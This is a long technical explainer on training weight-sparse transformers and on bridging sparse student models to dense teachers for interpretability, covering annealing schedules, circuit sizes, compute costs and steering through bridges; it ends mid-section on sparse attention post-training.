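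The researchers also tried a smoother method, which adds a differentiable estimate of $L_0$ to the loss as a penalty. With a strong penalty, the network often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so they limited how much sparsity the penalty could cause. Even then, the loss on a small language-modelling task was slightly higher than with the simple cut at every level of sparsity.

### Going from dense to sparse

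The network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights it may keep falls linearly over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models). Under the half-training schedule, if $f$ is the final fraction of nonzero weights and $t \le \tfrac12$ is the share of training completed, the fraction allowed at $t$ is $1 - 2t(1-f)$. For $f = 0.001$, half the weights remain a quarter of the way through training, and 10% remain at the 45% mark. The network loses 99% of the remaining weights over the next 5% of training.

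Gao and colleagues found that sparser networks need larger learning rates, so they multiply the usual schedule (a short warmup, then a decline) by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$. In this example, the factor grows to 1.4 times its initial value when half the weights remain, 3.2 times when 10% remain and about 32 times at the end. The learning rate therefore rises steeply until the annealing stops, then declines with the usual schedule, a shape they call a sharkfin. When they removed the factor, annealing gave no benefit.

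With the factor in place, they report that a long annealing period helps substantially, but they also mention that schedules that removed most weights within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. It is therefore unclear how much of the long dense phase is necessary, which matters because that phase would take a lot of compute in a bigger model.

A bug made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. Fixing it made the models very slightly worse in both capability and interpretability, so the researchers left it in.

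### Activations and the bigram table

The models' activations are also mildly sparse. A function called AbsTopK keeps the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, so $(0.3, -2.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ becomes $(0, -2.1, 0, 0)$. The models apply it each time a sublayer reads from the residual stream, computes an intermediate value or writes its result. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

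AbsTopK does not act on the residual stream itself, but as the weights became sparser, the residual stream still moved towards having many values near zero and a few large ones. Because residual channels are rarely exactly zero, the researchers measured this shift with kurtosis, which is high for such distributions.

The bigram table is the exception to weight sparsity. It is a dense matrix with one row and one column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. The network looks up the current token's row and adds it to the scores for the next token. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but each is easy to interpret because it shows how readily one token follows another. Without the table, the sparse weights would have to store these frequencies, and removing it raised the loss. A circuit in the rest of the network therefore explains only how the final prediction differs from the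 table's prediction.

The researchers tested several smaller choices too:

| Choice | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate warmup over the first 1% of training | Stability | Critical at high learning rates, and a longer warmup helped slightly |
| Limiting the root-mean-square of the gradient to 1 | Stability | Essential |
| Attention sinks, which let a head attend to nothing | Simpler attention | Cleaner circuits and little effect on the loss |
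| Attention heads with only 16 channels | Heads with a single role | Seemed to help, but makes poorer use of the hardware |
| No positional embeddings | Fewer components | Almost no effect on the loss |

Dropping positional embeddings may have reduced readability somewhat. In earlier models that had separate read-only channels for position, the activations inside attention heads were sparser.

### Dead neurons

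The third neuron in the worked example lost its last incoming weight. If it also loses its outgoing weights, training can't bring it back. Suppose a neuron without a bias has incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $u$, so that it adds $u\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ to the residual stream. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that contribution, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w} = (g\cdot u)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial u} = \sigma(w\cdot x)\,g.$$

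When $w$ and $u$ are both zero, their gradients are also zero, because $\sigma(0) = 0$ for the nonlinearity in these models. The neuron is then dead, although it still uses memory and computation. A neuron can recover if only its incoming weights or only its outgoing weights are zero.

To reduce the number of dead neurons, Gao and colleagues kept at least four nonzero weights in every neuron and attention channel. This rule raised the loss, and its effect on interpretability was unclear. They are not sure they would use it again, since it may preserve useless neurons, which could make a random sample look less interpretable than the working parts of the network. Many neurons still died, and the researchers hope for better ways to restart them. They also suspect that the training procedure explores too few of the possible arrangements of nonzero weights.

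### Circuits sixteen times smaller

To test whether sparse training makes circuits simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the network chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quote. Another is to follow a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable was defined earlier as a set or a string. For each task, they used a pruning method to search for the smallest circuit that still reached a given loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

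The researchers measured a circuit's size by its number of edges and averaged sizes with the geometric mean so that one huge circuit would not dominate. For example, the geometric mean of 100 and 10,000 edges is 1,000. They compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

Comparing the two at the same pretraining loss is sensible, since a weaker model might have smaller circuits because it does less. The sparse and dense models also predicted much the same tokens well or badly. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starting points. But the sparse model had no teacher, so the result leaves open whether the dense model contains the same small circuits in a tangled form or performs the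 tasks in another way.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, an independent replication with mostly similar results, Drori (2026) trained sparse and dense models on short stories in ordinary English. The sparse models had smaller circuits for choosing between "he" and "she" and between "him" and "her". For deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

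Drori also found that the pruning method can produce small circuits that misrepresent the network they came from. The factor of 16 may therefore partly reflect misleading circuits, and Drori recommends repeating the comparison with a more faithful method. The test of single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids this problem because it doesn't use pruned circuits. In the two sparse models, the interpretable weights were concentrated among those with the largest effect on the loss, and about a quarter of these large-effect weights passed the test. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large. So sparse training seems to make the network's parts easier to interpret, though the exact factor is uncertain.

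### The frontier between capability and circuit size

Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and 7.4 million to 1.9 billion total weights, including zeros. They plotted each model's pretraining loss against the average size of its circuits. When they lowered the number of nonzero weights, $L_0$, without changing the total, the circuits shrank but the loss rose. The best models form a frontier along which lower loss comes with larger circuits.

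With the number of nonzero weights ($L_0$) fixed, widening the model improved the whole frontier between loss and circuit size, giving both a lower loss and smaller circuits. For example, two networks have 1.9 million nonzero weights each, but one has 29.7 million weights in total and the other has 475.1 million. The larger network has the same number of layers but is four times as wide, so each neuron has on average a quarter as many connections, which should make the neurons easier to trace.

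The larger network also has more freedom in where to put its connections. One weight in 16 is nonzero in the smaller network and one in 256 in the larger. Specifying the positions of the nonzero weights takes

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{L_0}$$

bits, where $N$ is the total number of weights. This comes to about 5.4 bits per nonzero weight in the smaller network and 9.4 in the larger. The larger network can therefore express more with the same number of connections, which explains how its loss can fall while its circuits shrink.

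Gao and colleagues report that training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it did not improve the trade-off between the two.

A node is easier to explain if it is simply on or off, so the researchers also restricted every node in their circuits to two values and measured how well the circuits still worked. The results were noisy, but wider networks tended to do better, as they did on circuit size. At a fixed width, networks with more nonzero weights did better, even though those with fewer had smaller circuits. This may be because a network with few connections has to pack more information into the strength of each activation. Reducing $L_0$ as far as possible could then give a student with very small circuits whose nodes are harder to explain.

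These results suggest making the student as wide as the budget allows, then adjusting $L_0$ to balance a close match to the teacher against small circuits. The distillation loss would replace the pretraining loss as the measure of the student's capability.

### Why sparse training is so expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar capability. The zeros don't reduce the computation because ordinary software multiplies by them anyway. In the network with 475.1 million weights, 255 of every 256 multiplications by a weight contribute nothing.

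Skipping the zeros is difficult on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for training neural networks. Most of a GPU's speed comes from its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. To supply the Tensor Cores with data fast enough, the GPU moves whole rectangular tiles of each matrix, zeros included, into fast memory next to them.

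A GPU could skip a tile that held only zeros, but scattered nonzero weights almost never leave a tile empty. A tile of 128 by 256 entries has 32,768 weights. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, as in the sparsest models, the tile will contain about 33 nonzero weights on average, and the GPU has to process all of it. Larger gaps between nonzero weights would help only if they lined up to leave whole tiles empty, and picking the largest entries regardless of position doesn't line them up.

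Gao and colleagues considered two ways around this. The first is to use the GPU's general-purpose cores, which can handle individual weights. Based on peak speeds alone, these would be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. In practice, the researchers report an advantage when fewer than 1% are nonzero, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory is slow. The second is to use a format that some Tensor Cores support, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and the gain in their tests was generally smaller.

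For each weight matrix, a training step needs three large multiplications: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass gradients back to earlier layers, and one to compute the gradient of the weights. The first two use the sparse weights, but the third multiplies activations by gradients and produces a gradient for every weight, including the zeros. In a dense network, the three take about the same time, so even if the first two took no time, a step would be at most about three times faster.

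Training still needs the gradients of zero weights. In the worked example, the new connection of 0.090 formed because its gradient was available while the weight was still zero. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which weights will be kept, or spreading that calculation over many steps. AdamW also uses memory to store running averages for every weight. When the researchers kept only the most important averages, training got noticeably worse.

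They did not use their faster sparse routines to train the models, because that would have meant restructuring their code and slowing their research. Some of the factor of 100 to 1,000 is therefore avoidable, but they argue that the rest would remain even on specialised chips. A chip for scattered weights needs extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

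### Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights

In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues still describe scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while preserving interpretability as a challenge. Barez and colleagues repeat that limit in their November 2026 survey and name training instability and scalability as the method's main weaknesses. Beyond the computational difficulty, a larger network that trained successfully might still have unreadable circuits. Even in the existing models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider networks might fix this, or that networks may work better with a little superposition, in which case sparse weights alone would never remove it.

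Later improvements have been modest. Drori released training code that ran about three times faster in tests, which is useful but small beside a factor of 100. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* also describes a different model design, which joins a sparse core to a dense output layer, and reports better results than with a fully sparse network. The dense output layer is harder to read, though, since each of its inputs can affect every token's score.

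*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti et al., 2026) addresses the hardware problem in order to make language models more efficient. It introduces a compact storage format and GPU routines for scattered zeros in a transformer's MLP layers. Faster routines of this kind would not by themselves remove the long dense phase of the annealing schedule or the need for gradients on zero weights.

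Limiting activations instead of weights takes less compute, but the connections can remain dense. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of interpretability, and its loss followed a power law in width and sparsity. A moderate increase in width could make up for extreme sparsity, much as a wider network makes up for a lower $L_0$.

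Another response is to avoid training a sparse network from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, cite the extra computation as a reason to decompose the weights of an existing dense model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways forward, extracting sparse circuits from dense models and making training more efficient.

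Gao and colleagues mainly want to use this method to train a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. They do not expect to train frontier models with it. For a more capable teacher, they propose training a sparse student on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusal, so that the student has to reproduce only a small part of what the teacher can do.

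## Linking the student to the teacher layer by layer

Ordinary training does not fix which layer performs each step of a computation. In one weight-sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained without a teacher, the MLP in layer 0 detects the type of an opening quote, and an attention head in layer 10 copies this information to the end of the string. Another network could copy it in layer 3 and make the same predictions. To explain a teacher with a student, researchers need to know which of the student's internal states correspond to which of the teacher's, and training the student only to match the teacher's outputs does not establish this correspondence.

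Comparing two separately trained networks part by part doesn't tell researchers much. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They then compared circuits from the dense version with circuits from a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two sets of circuits shared few groups of connections, in some cases hardly more than chance would produce. They seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Some of the mismatch may arise only because the two networks do the same job in differently numbered heads. Even so, a researcher couldn't count on finding a circuit from the sparse network at the same place in the dense one.

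Gao and colleagues train the student together with a series of bridges that translate between its residual stream and the teacher's at every depth.

### A bridge before every sublayer

Each bridge sits just before an attention or MLP sublayer. A transformer with four layers has eight sublayers, numbered here from 0 to 7, and so needs eight bridges. Let $h^T_i$ be the teacher's residual stream at one token position just before sublayer $i$, and let $h^S_i$ be the student's. The bridge has an encoder $f_i$ from teacher to student and a decoder $g_i$ from student to teacher:

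$$f_i(h^T_i) = \mathrm{AbsTopK}(h^T_i E_i), \qquad g_i(h^S_i) = h^S_i D_i.$$

If the teacher has $d_T$ channels and the student has $d_S$, then $E_i$ and $D_i$ are learned matrices of size $d_T \times d_S$ and $d_S \times d_T$, respectively. As in the student, AbsTopK keeps only the values furthest from zero. Row $c$ of $D_i$ is the direction in the teacher's residual stream that corresponds to the student's channel $c$.

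The simplicity of the bridges matters because a deep network in place of $f_i$ could carry out steps that the student had failed to learn, and a good match would then be poor evidence about the student. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes a related failure inside a single model. An unconstrained map between sparse descriptions of neighbouring layers produced very concentrated connections, but it had absorbed the computation between the layers and did not preserve the information that mattered for the output. Gao and colleagues' bridges also translate each token position separately, so they cannot move information between positions as an attention head does.

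Gao and colleagues note that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder, a common interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder converts a network's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Ideally, each number, called a latent, represents one concept. In a bridge, the list of latents is the student's residual stream.

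Suppose the teacher's two channels hold the three overlapping features $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ from the superposition example, and the student has three channels, one per feature. The encoder computes the dot product of the teacher's state with each feature's direction and keeps only the product with the largest absolute value. The decoder then adds up the directions, each multiplied by its channel's value.

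| Features present | Teacher's state | Encoder's output | Decoded again | Student's own state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $(0, 0, -1)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ |

In the second row, the encoder's output represents a negative amount of $f_3$, even though $f_3$ isn't present. Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct the teacher's state would not correct this, because the reconstruction is already perfect. The bridge is also trained to match the state that the student reaches when it processes the same text by itself, and the bridge's output is far from that state.

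The student's nonzero weights also connect the latents at one depth to those at the next, whereas separately trained autoencoders have no such weights between them.

Gao and colleagues do not train the round trip from teacher to student and back directly. But because the decoder is linear, the error of the round trip is

$$g_i(f_i(h^T_i)) - h^T_i = \big[g_i(h^S_i) - h^T_i\big] + \big[f_i(h^T_i) - h^S_i\big]D_i,$$

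which is the decoder's own error plus the encoder's error after translation. If both are small, the bridge is also a good autoencoder, unless $D_i$ greatly magnifies the encoder's error. The encoder's error cannot reach zero, though. The encoder outputs exact zeros in most channels, while the student's residual stream has many small values that are not quite zero. If the encoder may use a quarter of the channels, and the smallest three quarters contribute 3% of the squared length of the student's state, then the encoder's relative squared error is at least 3%.

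### Four losses

The student's training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal L_{\text{NMSE}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal L_{T\to S} + \lambda_3 \mathcal L_{S\to T}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss when the student runs alone. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the importance of the other terms.

The normalised mean squared error measures how well each half of the bridge predicts the other network's state. With $L$ the number of sublayers,

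$$\mathcal L_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} \Big[\mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h^T_i), h^S_i\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h^S_i), h^T_i\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{NMSE}(\hat x, x) = \frac{\mathbb E\|\hat x - x\|^2}{\mathbb E\|x\|^2}.$$

Gao and colleagues don't specify their normalisation, but dividing by the average squared length is a common choice. Some such division is necessary if this loss also trains the student. Otherwise, the student could reduce the encoder's error by shrinking its whole residual stream. This wouldn't change its predictions, because each sublayer begins by rescaling its input to a standard size.

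The last two parts use hybrid passes. Let $M_i$ stand for sublayer $i$ together with the addition of its result to the residual stream, so that $h_{i+1} = M_i(h_i)$. Let $U$ be the final step, which turns the residual stream into token probabilities, and let $p_T$ be the teacher's ordinary output. Then

$$\mathcal L_{T\to S} = \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_T \,\Big\|\, \big(U^S \circ M^S_{L-1} \circ \cdots \circ M^S_i \circ f_i\big)(h^T_i)\Big),$$

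$$\mathcal L_{S\to T} = \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_T \,\Big\|\, \big(U^T \circ M^T_{L-1} \circ \cdots \circ M^T_i \circ g_i\big)(h^S_i)\Big).$$

In a teacher-first pass, the teacher runs as far as sublayer $i$, the encoder translates its state, and the student finishes. In a student-first pass, the student starts, the decoder translates, and the teacher finishes. In both cases the output should match what the teacher would have predicted by itself. (Gao and colleagues' appendix labels the last sublayer $L$, but by their own numbering it is $L-1$.)

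### What each loss prevents

Gao and colleagues do not report what happens if one of these losses is left out, but the definitions make the likely failures fairly clear.

Without the squared error, the encoder could write to channels that the student never uses when it runs alone. Suppose the student normally stores the quote type in channel 5. Channel 9 is always zero in normal runs, but its outgoing weights have a similar effect. The encoder could then put the teacher's quote type in channel 9, and every teacher-first pass would still predict the right quote. The bridge would then bypass any circuit a researcher had found through channel 5. The squared error discourages this because the student's own state has the quote type in channel 5 and a zero in channel 9.

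Squared error alone has a different weakness, which is that it treats all directions in the residual stream equally. For example, one teacher channel is $+10$ or $-10$ depending on something irrelevant to the next token, and another is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ depending on the quote type. A decoder that reproduces the first channel perfectly and always outputs zero for the second has a normalised error of

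$$\frac{0.5^2}{10^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.0025.$$

Although the error is only a quarter of one percent, the teacher can no longer predict the correct quote. The student-first passes would reveal this problem immediately.

Both kinds of hybrid pass are needed because each detects a timing error that the other misses. Suppose the teacher copies the quote type to the end of the string in sublayer 4, one of its attention sublayers. If the student copies it early, in sublayer 2, a teacher-first pass that switches just before sublayer 3 or 4 will fail, because the teacher has not yet copied the quote type and the student's remaining sublayers contain no copying step. Every student-first pass works, because at worst both networks copy the quote type. If the student instead copies it late, in sublayer 6, every teacher-first pass works, but the student-first passes that switch just before sublayer 5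 or 6 fail. Both losses must be low before we can conclude that the two networks have done the same work by the same depth, at least where the later sublayers do not repeat it.

If Gao and colleagues dropped the language-modelling loss, nothing would directly train the student's predictions when it runs alone, which is how researchers run it to extract circuits. The student would still learn a good deal, because the teacher-first pass with $i = 0$ takes only the token embeddings from the teacher. For explaining the teacher, a distillation loss might be better than the language-modelling loss, because the student running alone would also learn the teacher's mistakes.

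Bridges force the student to do corresponding work at corresponding depths, but on ordinary text even all four losses together do not guarantee that it learns the right mechanism. The student that picks the closing quote from the function name could still satisfy all four losses if function name and quote type always go together in the training text. At any depth where the teacher has a state that stands for the quote type, the encoder can translate it into the student's state for the function name, so every hybrid pass gives the right answer.

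### Two networks, 256 mixtures

At each of eight sublayers, a pass could use either the teacher or the student, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible mixtures. The number that switch networks exactly $k$ times is $2\binom{7}{k}$:

| Switches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | 2 | 14 | 42 | 70 | 70 | 42 | 14 | 2 |

The KL losses use one teacher-first and one student-first pass for each of the eight bridges, 16 in total. Fourteen of these are the mixtures with one switch. The other two cross the bridge before sublayer 0, so one network supplies only the token embeddings and the other runs all eight sublayers. Training does not use the remaining 240 mixtures.

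Gao and colleagues say that they would ideally train on every mixture, and describe the single-switch passes as a first-order approximation. If every bridge were exact, each translation would produce the state that the other network would have reached by itself, and a pass could switch any number of times without introducing error. If each bridge makes a small error, the errors from several switches should roughly add up, so keeping each one small keeps the total small. The approximation fails when errors compound, for example when a slightly wrong state causes a larger error in the student and the next bridge magnifies it.

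This limitation complicates testing whether the student's sublayer 4 does the same job as the teacher's by running the teacher with only that sublayer replaced. Such a pass switches between the models twice. The student's output after sublayer 4 comes from a translated state rather than a normal run, so the next decoder has not been trained directly on states like it. If the test fails, the cause could be the bridges rather than any difference between the two sublayers.

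The mixtures are limited to one switch to save compute. The teacher-first passes run $8 + 7 + \cdots + 1 = 36$ student sublayers, on top of the eight in the student's own run. If training computes every term at every step, the student does 5.5 times as much work as it would without bridges. The teacher runs another 36 sublayers for the student-first passes. A 12-layer network, such as the smallest GPT-2, has 24 sublayers and about 16.8 million mixtures, and the single-switch passes run 300 student sublayers per step. Sampling a few mixtures at random would include multiple switches with little extra compute, though Gao and colleagues don't report trying it.

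### Choices in practice

Gao and colleagues used a dense four-layer teacher and four-layer students. Equal depth makes the pairing automatic, but it relies on the strong assumption that each student MLP can use far fewer connections per neuron to do what the matching teacher MLP does. If a sparse network needs two steps to do what a dense network does in one, an equally deep student must either match the teacher poorly or find a more tangled solution. A student with twice as many layers and a bridge at every second sublayer would relax this assumption, but researchers would have less information about the intermediate steps.

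A student narrower than its teacher generally cannot reproduce the teacher's full state, because the decoder is a linear map from $d_S$ channels and its outputs can vary in at most $d_S$ directions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the student should be much wider than the teacher, with room for every feature the teacher packs into overlapping directions. Typical sparse autoencoders have millions of latents. Gao and colleagues' sparse models have only thousands of channels, and the researchers do not give the widths of the bridged students.

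They do not give the loss weights either. With eight bridges, the loss contains 16 squared errors, 16 KL terms and a single language-modelling term. With every weight set to one, the student's own predictions could easily count for little in the total, and for even less in a deeper network. Averaging over bridges instead of summing would prevent this. Anyone repeating the work would have to search for good weights while also tuning the learning rate and sparsity schedule.

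The teacher should stay frozen. Gao and colleagues start from an existing dense model and describe training only the student and the bridges. Training the teacher as well would make the match easier, because each network could move towards the other, but the student would then be matched to a different model from the one researchers wanted to understand. A frozen teacher still adds computation, because in a student-first pass the gradient has to travel back through the teacher's later sublayers to reach the decoder and the student. Training bridges therefore requires full access to the teacher's weights, so it isn't possible when a company offers only its model's outputs.

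The training text determines where the student matches the teacher. A low squared error averaged over Python code doesn't show that the two match on poetry, and the hybrid passes only reveal mistakes that change predictions on the training text. Text close to the teacher's own training data is the natural choice. Adding examples that break common coincidences, such as single quotes after `print(`, would help, because they would raise the loss of the function-name student. Training only on the simple, repetitive part of the Python data, as Gao and colleagues did for some smaller models, probably leaves more coincidences intact.

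### Turning a change in the student into a change in the teacher

A bridge also lets researchers edit the teacher through the student. Suppose that the student's channel $c$, at the input to sublayer $i$, seems to stand for the quote type. The researcher runs the student on a double-quoted prompt $x$ and on a matching single-quoted prompt $x'$. If $r_{t,c}$ is the value that the sublayer reads from channel $c$ at token $t$, the change to make in the student is

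$$\delta_t = r_{t,c}(x') - r_{t,c}(x).$$

Row $c$ of the decoder $D_i$ gives the matching direction in the teacher, but its scale needs correcting. The bridges translate the residual stream itself. Each sublayer reads the stream only after RMSNorm, which divides it by its root mean square, $\mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d \sum_j h_j^2}$. Gao and colleagues make their changes after this division, because the values there are the ones that count as nodes in a circuit. If the decoder is accurate, then $h^T_i \approx h^S_i D_i$, and dividing both sides by $\mathrm{RMS}(h^T_i)$ gives

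$$\frac{h^T_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h^T_i)} \approx \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(h^S_i)}{\mathrm{RMS}(h^T_i)} \cdot \frac{h^S_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h^S_i)}\,D_i.$$

The decoder's weights therefore need to be multiplied by the ratio $\rho_i$ of the student's root mean square to the teacher's, which Gao and colleagues average over a reference set of texts. The change in what the teacher's sublayer $i$ reads at token $t$ is then

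$$\Delta_t = s\,\rho_i\,\delta_t\,D_i[c,:],$$

where $D_i[c,:]$ is row $c$ and $s$ is the steering strength. At $s = 0$ the teacher runs normally, and at $s = 1$ it receives the full change from a double-quoted to a single-quoted prompt. Over all tokens, $\Delta$ is an outer product, with one row for each token and one column for each teacher channel.

For example, the student's channel reads $+2$ on an opening double quote, $-2$ on an opening single quote and 0 on other tokens. On the opening quote, $\delta_t = -4$. The teacher has four channels, the decoder row is $(0.5, -0.25, 0, 1)$, and the teacher's residual stream is typically twice the size of the student's, so $\rho_i = 0.5$. At full strength, the change is

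$$1 \times 0.5 \times (-4) \times (0.5, -0.25, 0, 1) = (-1, 0.5, 0, -2).$$

At a strength of 0.5 the change is half as large, and on all other tokens it is zero. The researcher adds the change to the teacher's values and lets the teacher finish its computation. In Gao and colleagues' two tests, such changes moved the teacher's predictions in the expected direction.

The edit changes only what one sublayer reads. The residual stream keeps its original value, so later sublayers can still read the old quote type from it. A weak effect on the output therefore does not necessarily mean that the bridge has found the wrong direction.

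A strength of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the teacher's representation has changed completely. If the student stores the quote type in two channels that always agree, the decoder might give each channel half of the teacher's quote direction, so changing one would make only half the change. A decoder row can also be too broad. If the function name and the quote type always go together in the text, a single row could include the teacher's directions for both, and steering along it would change the closing quote whichever of the two the teacher uses.

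### Bridged students for narrow tasks

To save computation, Gao and colleagues propose matching a frontier model only on narrow tasks such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They think a bridged student trained this way could be useful for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

To study refusal, a developer might collect harmful requests and similar harmless ones, run the frontier model on them, and train the student and bridges on this text. The developer would then look for a small circuit in the student that separates the requests the frontier model refuses from those it answers. Changing a channel in that circuit, and using the bridge to make the corresponding change in the frontier model, should make the frontier model refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

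How much this would save is unclear, because even a narrow set of prompts may require broad computation. Judging whether a chemistry question is dangerous requires some knowledge of chemistry. The model's residual stream also holds the language, topic and style of the request, and the squared error penalises a student that leaves out any of them. The developer could reduce the weight of the squared error and rely more on the hybrid passes, which depend only on what affects the output. But that would leave the encoder freer to use channels that the student's own circuits don't use.

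Narrow text also makes shortcuts more likely. If most of the harmful requests in the collection mention weapons, a student that detects weapon words could appear to match a teacher that assesses intent. Broad training text would reveal the difference because it includes many harmless passages about weapons. A developer would need to add such contrasting examples to the narrow set deliberately, which requires some idea of the possible shortcuts.

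However closely the student matched the model on the collected prompts, it would leave the model's behaviour on all other inputs unexplained. This is a particular problem for deception, because developers can only train on the kinds they can already elicit or imitate, and a model might use a different mechanism in situations that the collection lacks. Failing to find a deception circuit in the student would therefore be evidence about the collected prompts at most. The circuits might also be too complicated to read. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in capable models to produce extremely large circuits even under optimistic assumptions, and researchers might need automated tools to make sense of them.

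They also propose a less direct use for bridges, linking dense models to the GPT-3-level sparse models they hope to train. Researchers could then compare the two to study how dense networks use superposition. The comparison might show researchers which circuit patterns to look for in frontier models, though it would not explain any particular one.

### Few replications so far

Public work on bridges was still scarce in December 2026. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of Gao and colleagues' paper continues to call its results on existing dense models preliminary. The accompanying release, described in OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, has model weights and lightweight code for running the models. Drori's independent training code can also train bridges, but Drori's published experiments interpret networks one at a time, as do those in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse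 Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which reuses the same story models.

At least one person, the Hugging Face user asher577, has trained and shared a bridged student. The model, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, has two layers, 1,024 channels and one nonzero weight in 64. It was trained on 3 billion tokens of simple English stories, and its teacher is a dense model from Drori's account whose name suggests a width of 128. With four sublayers, the pair has only 16 mixtures, and the loss covers eight hybrid passes, so it would be convenient for testing how well single-switch training extends to the other mixtures.

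If the teacher does have 128 channels, the encoder can use 256 nonzero values out of 1,024 to describe a state with only 128 dimensions. An autoencoder with that much freedom could reconstruct the teacher's state without finding meaningful features, so any interpretability would have to come mainly from the sparse weights. The model's page reports no losses, circuits or interventions, so the upload confirms that others can run the procedure but not that the student explains its teacher.

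## Starting from the teacher's own weights

A student that starts from random weights needs bridges because nothing else links its parts to the teacher's. It also takes far more compute to train than a dense model of similar ability. Researchers can avoid both problems by copying the teacher and making the copy sparse. At first the copy matches the teacher exactly, with the same heads and neurons in the same places. But the training that makes it sparse can also change how it works, so researchers still need to check that it corresponds to the teacher.

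### Gates on attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training a finished language model until its attention heads use very few of their connections between tokens, which they call attention edges. An attention edge carries a whole vector from one token position to another, whereas an edge in a weight-sparse circuit is a single weight.

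Ordinary attention uses every available edge at least slightly, because the softmax function that turns scores into attention weights never outputs exactly zero. Draye and colleagues therefore put a gate on each edge. If position $i$ has query vector $q_i$ and position $j$ has key vector $k_j$, the gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 (open) with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 (closed) otherwise, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The head's output at position $i$ is then

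$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ and $d$ is the number of channels in each key. For example, a head with $d = 4$ at the end of `print("hello` might have these scores:

| Token attended to | $q\cdot k$ | Chance that the gate is open | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening quote | 3 | 0.953 | 0.798 |
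| `hello` | 0 | 0.500 | 0.178 |
| `(` | −4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

The expected number of open edges is the sum of the third column, about 1.47. If only the first gate opens, the head outputs 0.798 times the opening quote's value vector. The remaining weights are not rescaled to make up for closed gates, so a head with every gate closed passes on no information.

The gates reuse the model's existing queries and keys, so the method adds no weights and the copy can start with all of the teacher's weights. Random gates disrupted the copy at first, but it recovered within a small number of training steps. A simpler design would keep a fixed number of edges for each position. Draye and colleagues rejected it partly because it forces every position to use at least one edge, while their sparse GPT-2 averages far less than one edge per position.

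### A ceiling on the loss

Training minimises the expected number of open edges while keeping the ordinary language-modelling loss, $\mathrm{CE}$, at or below a ceiling $\tau$:

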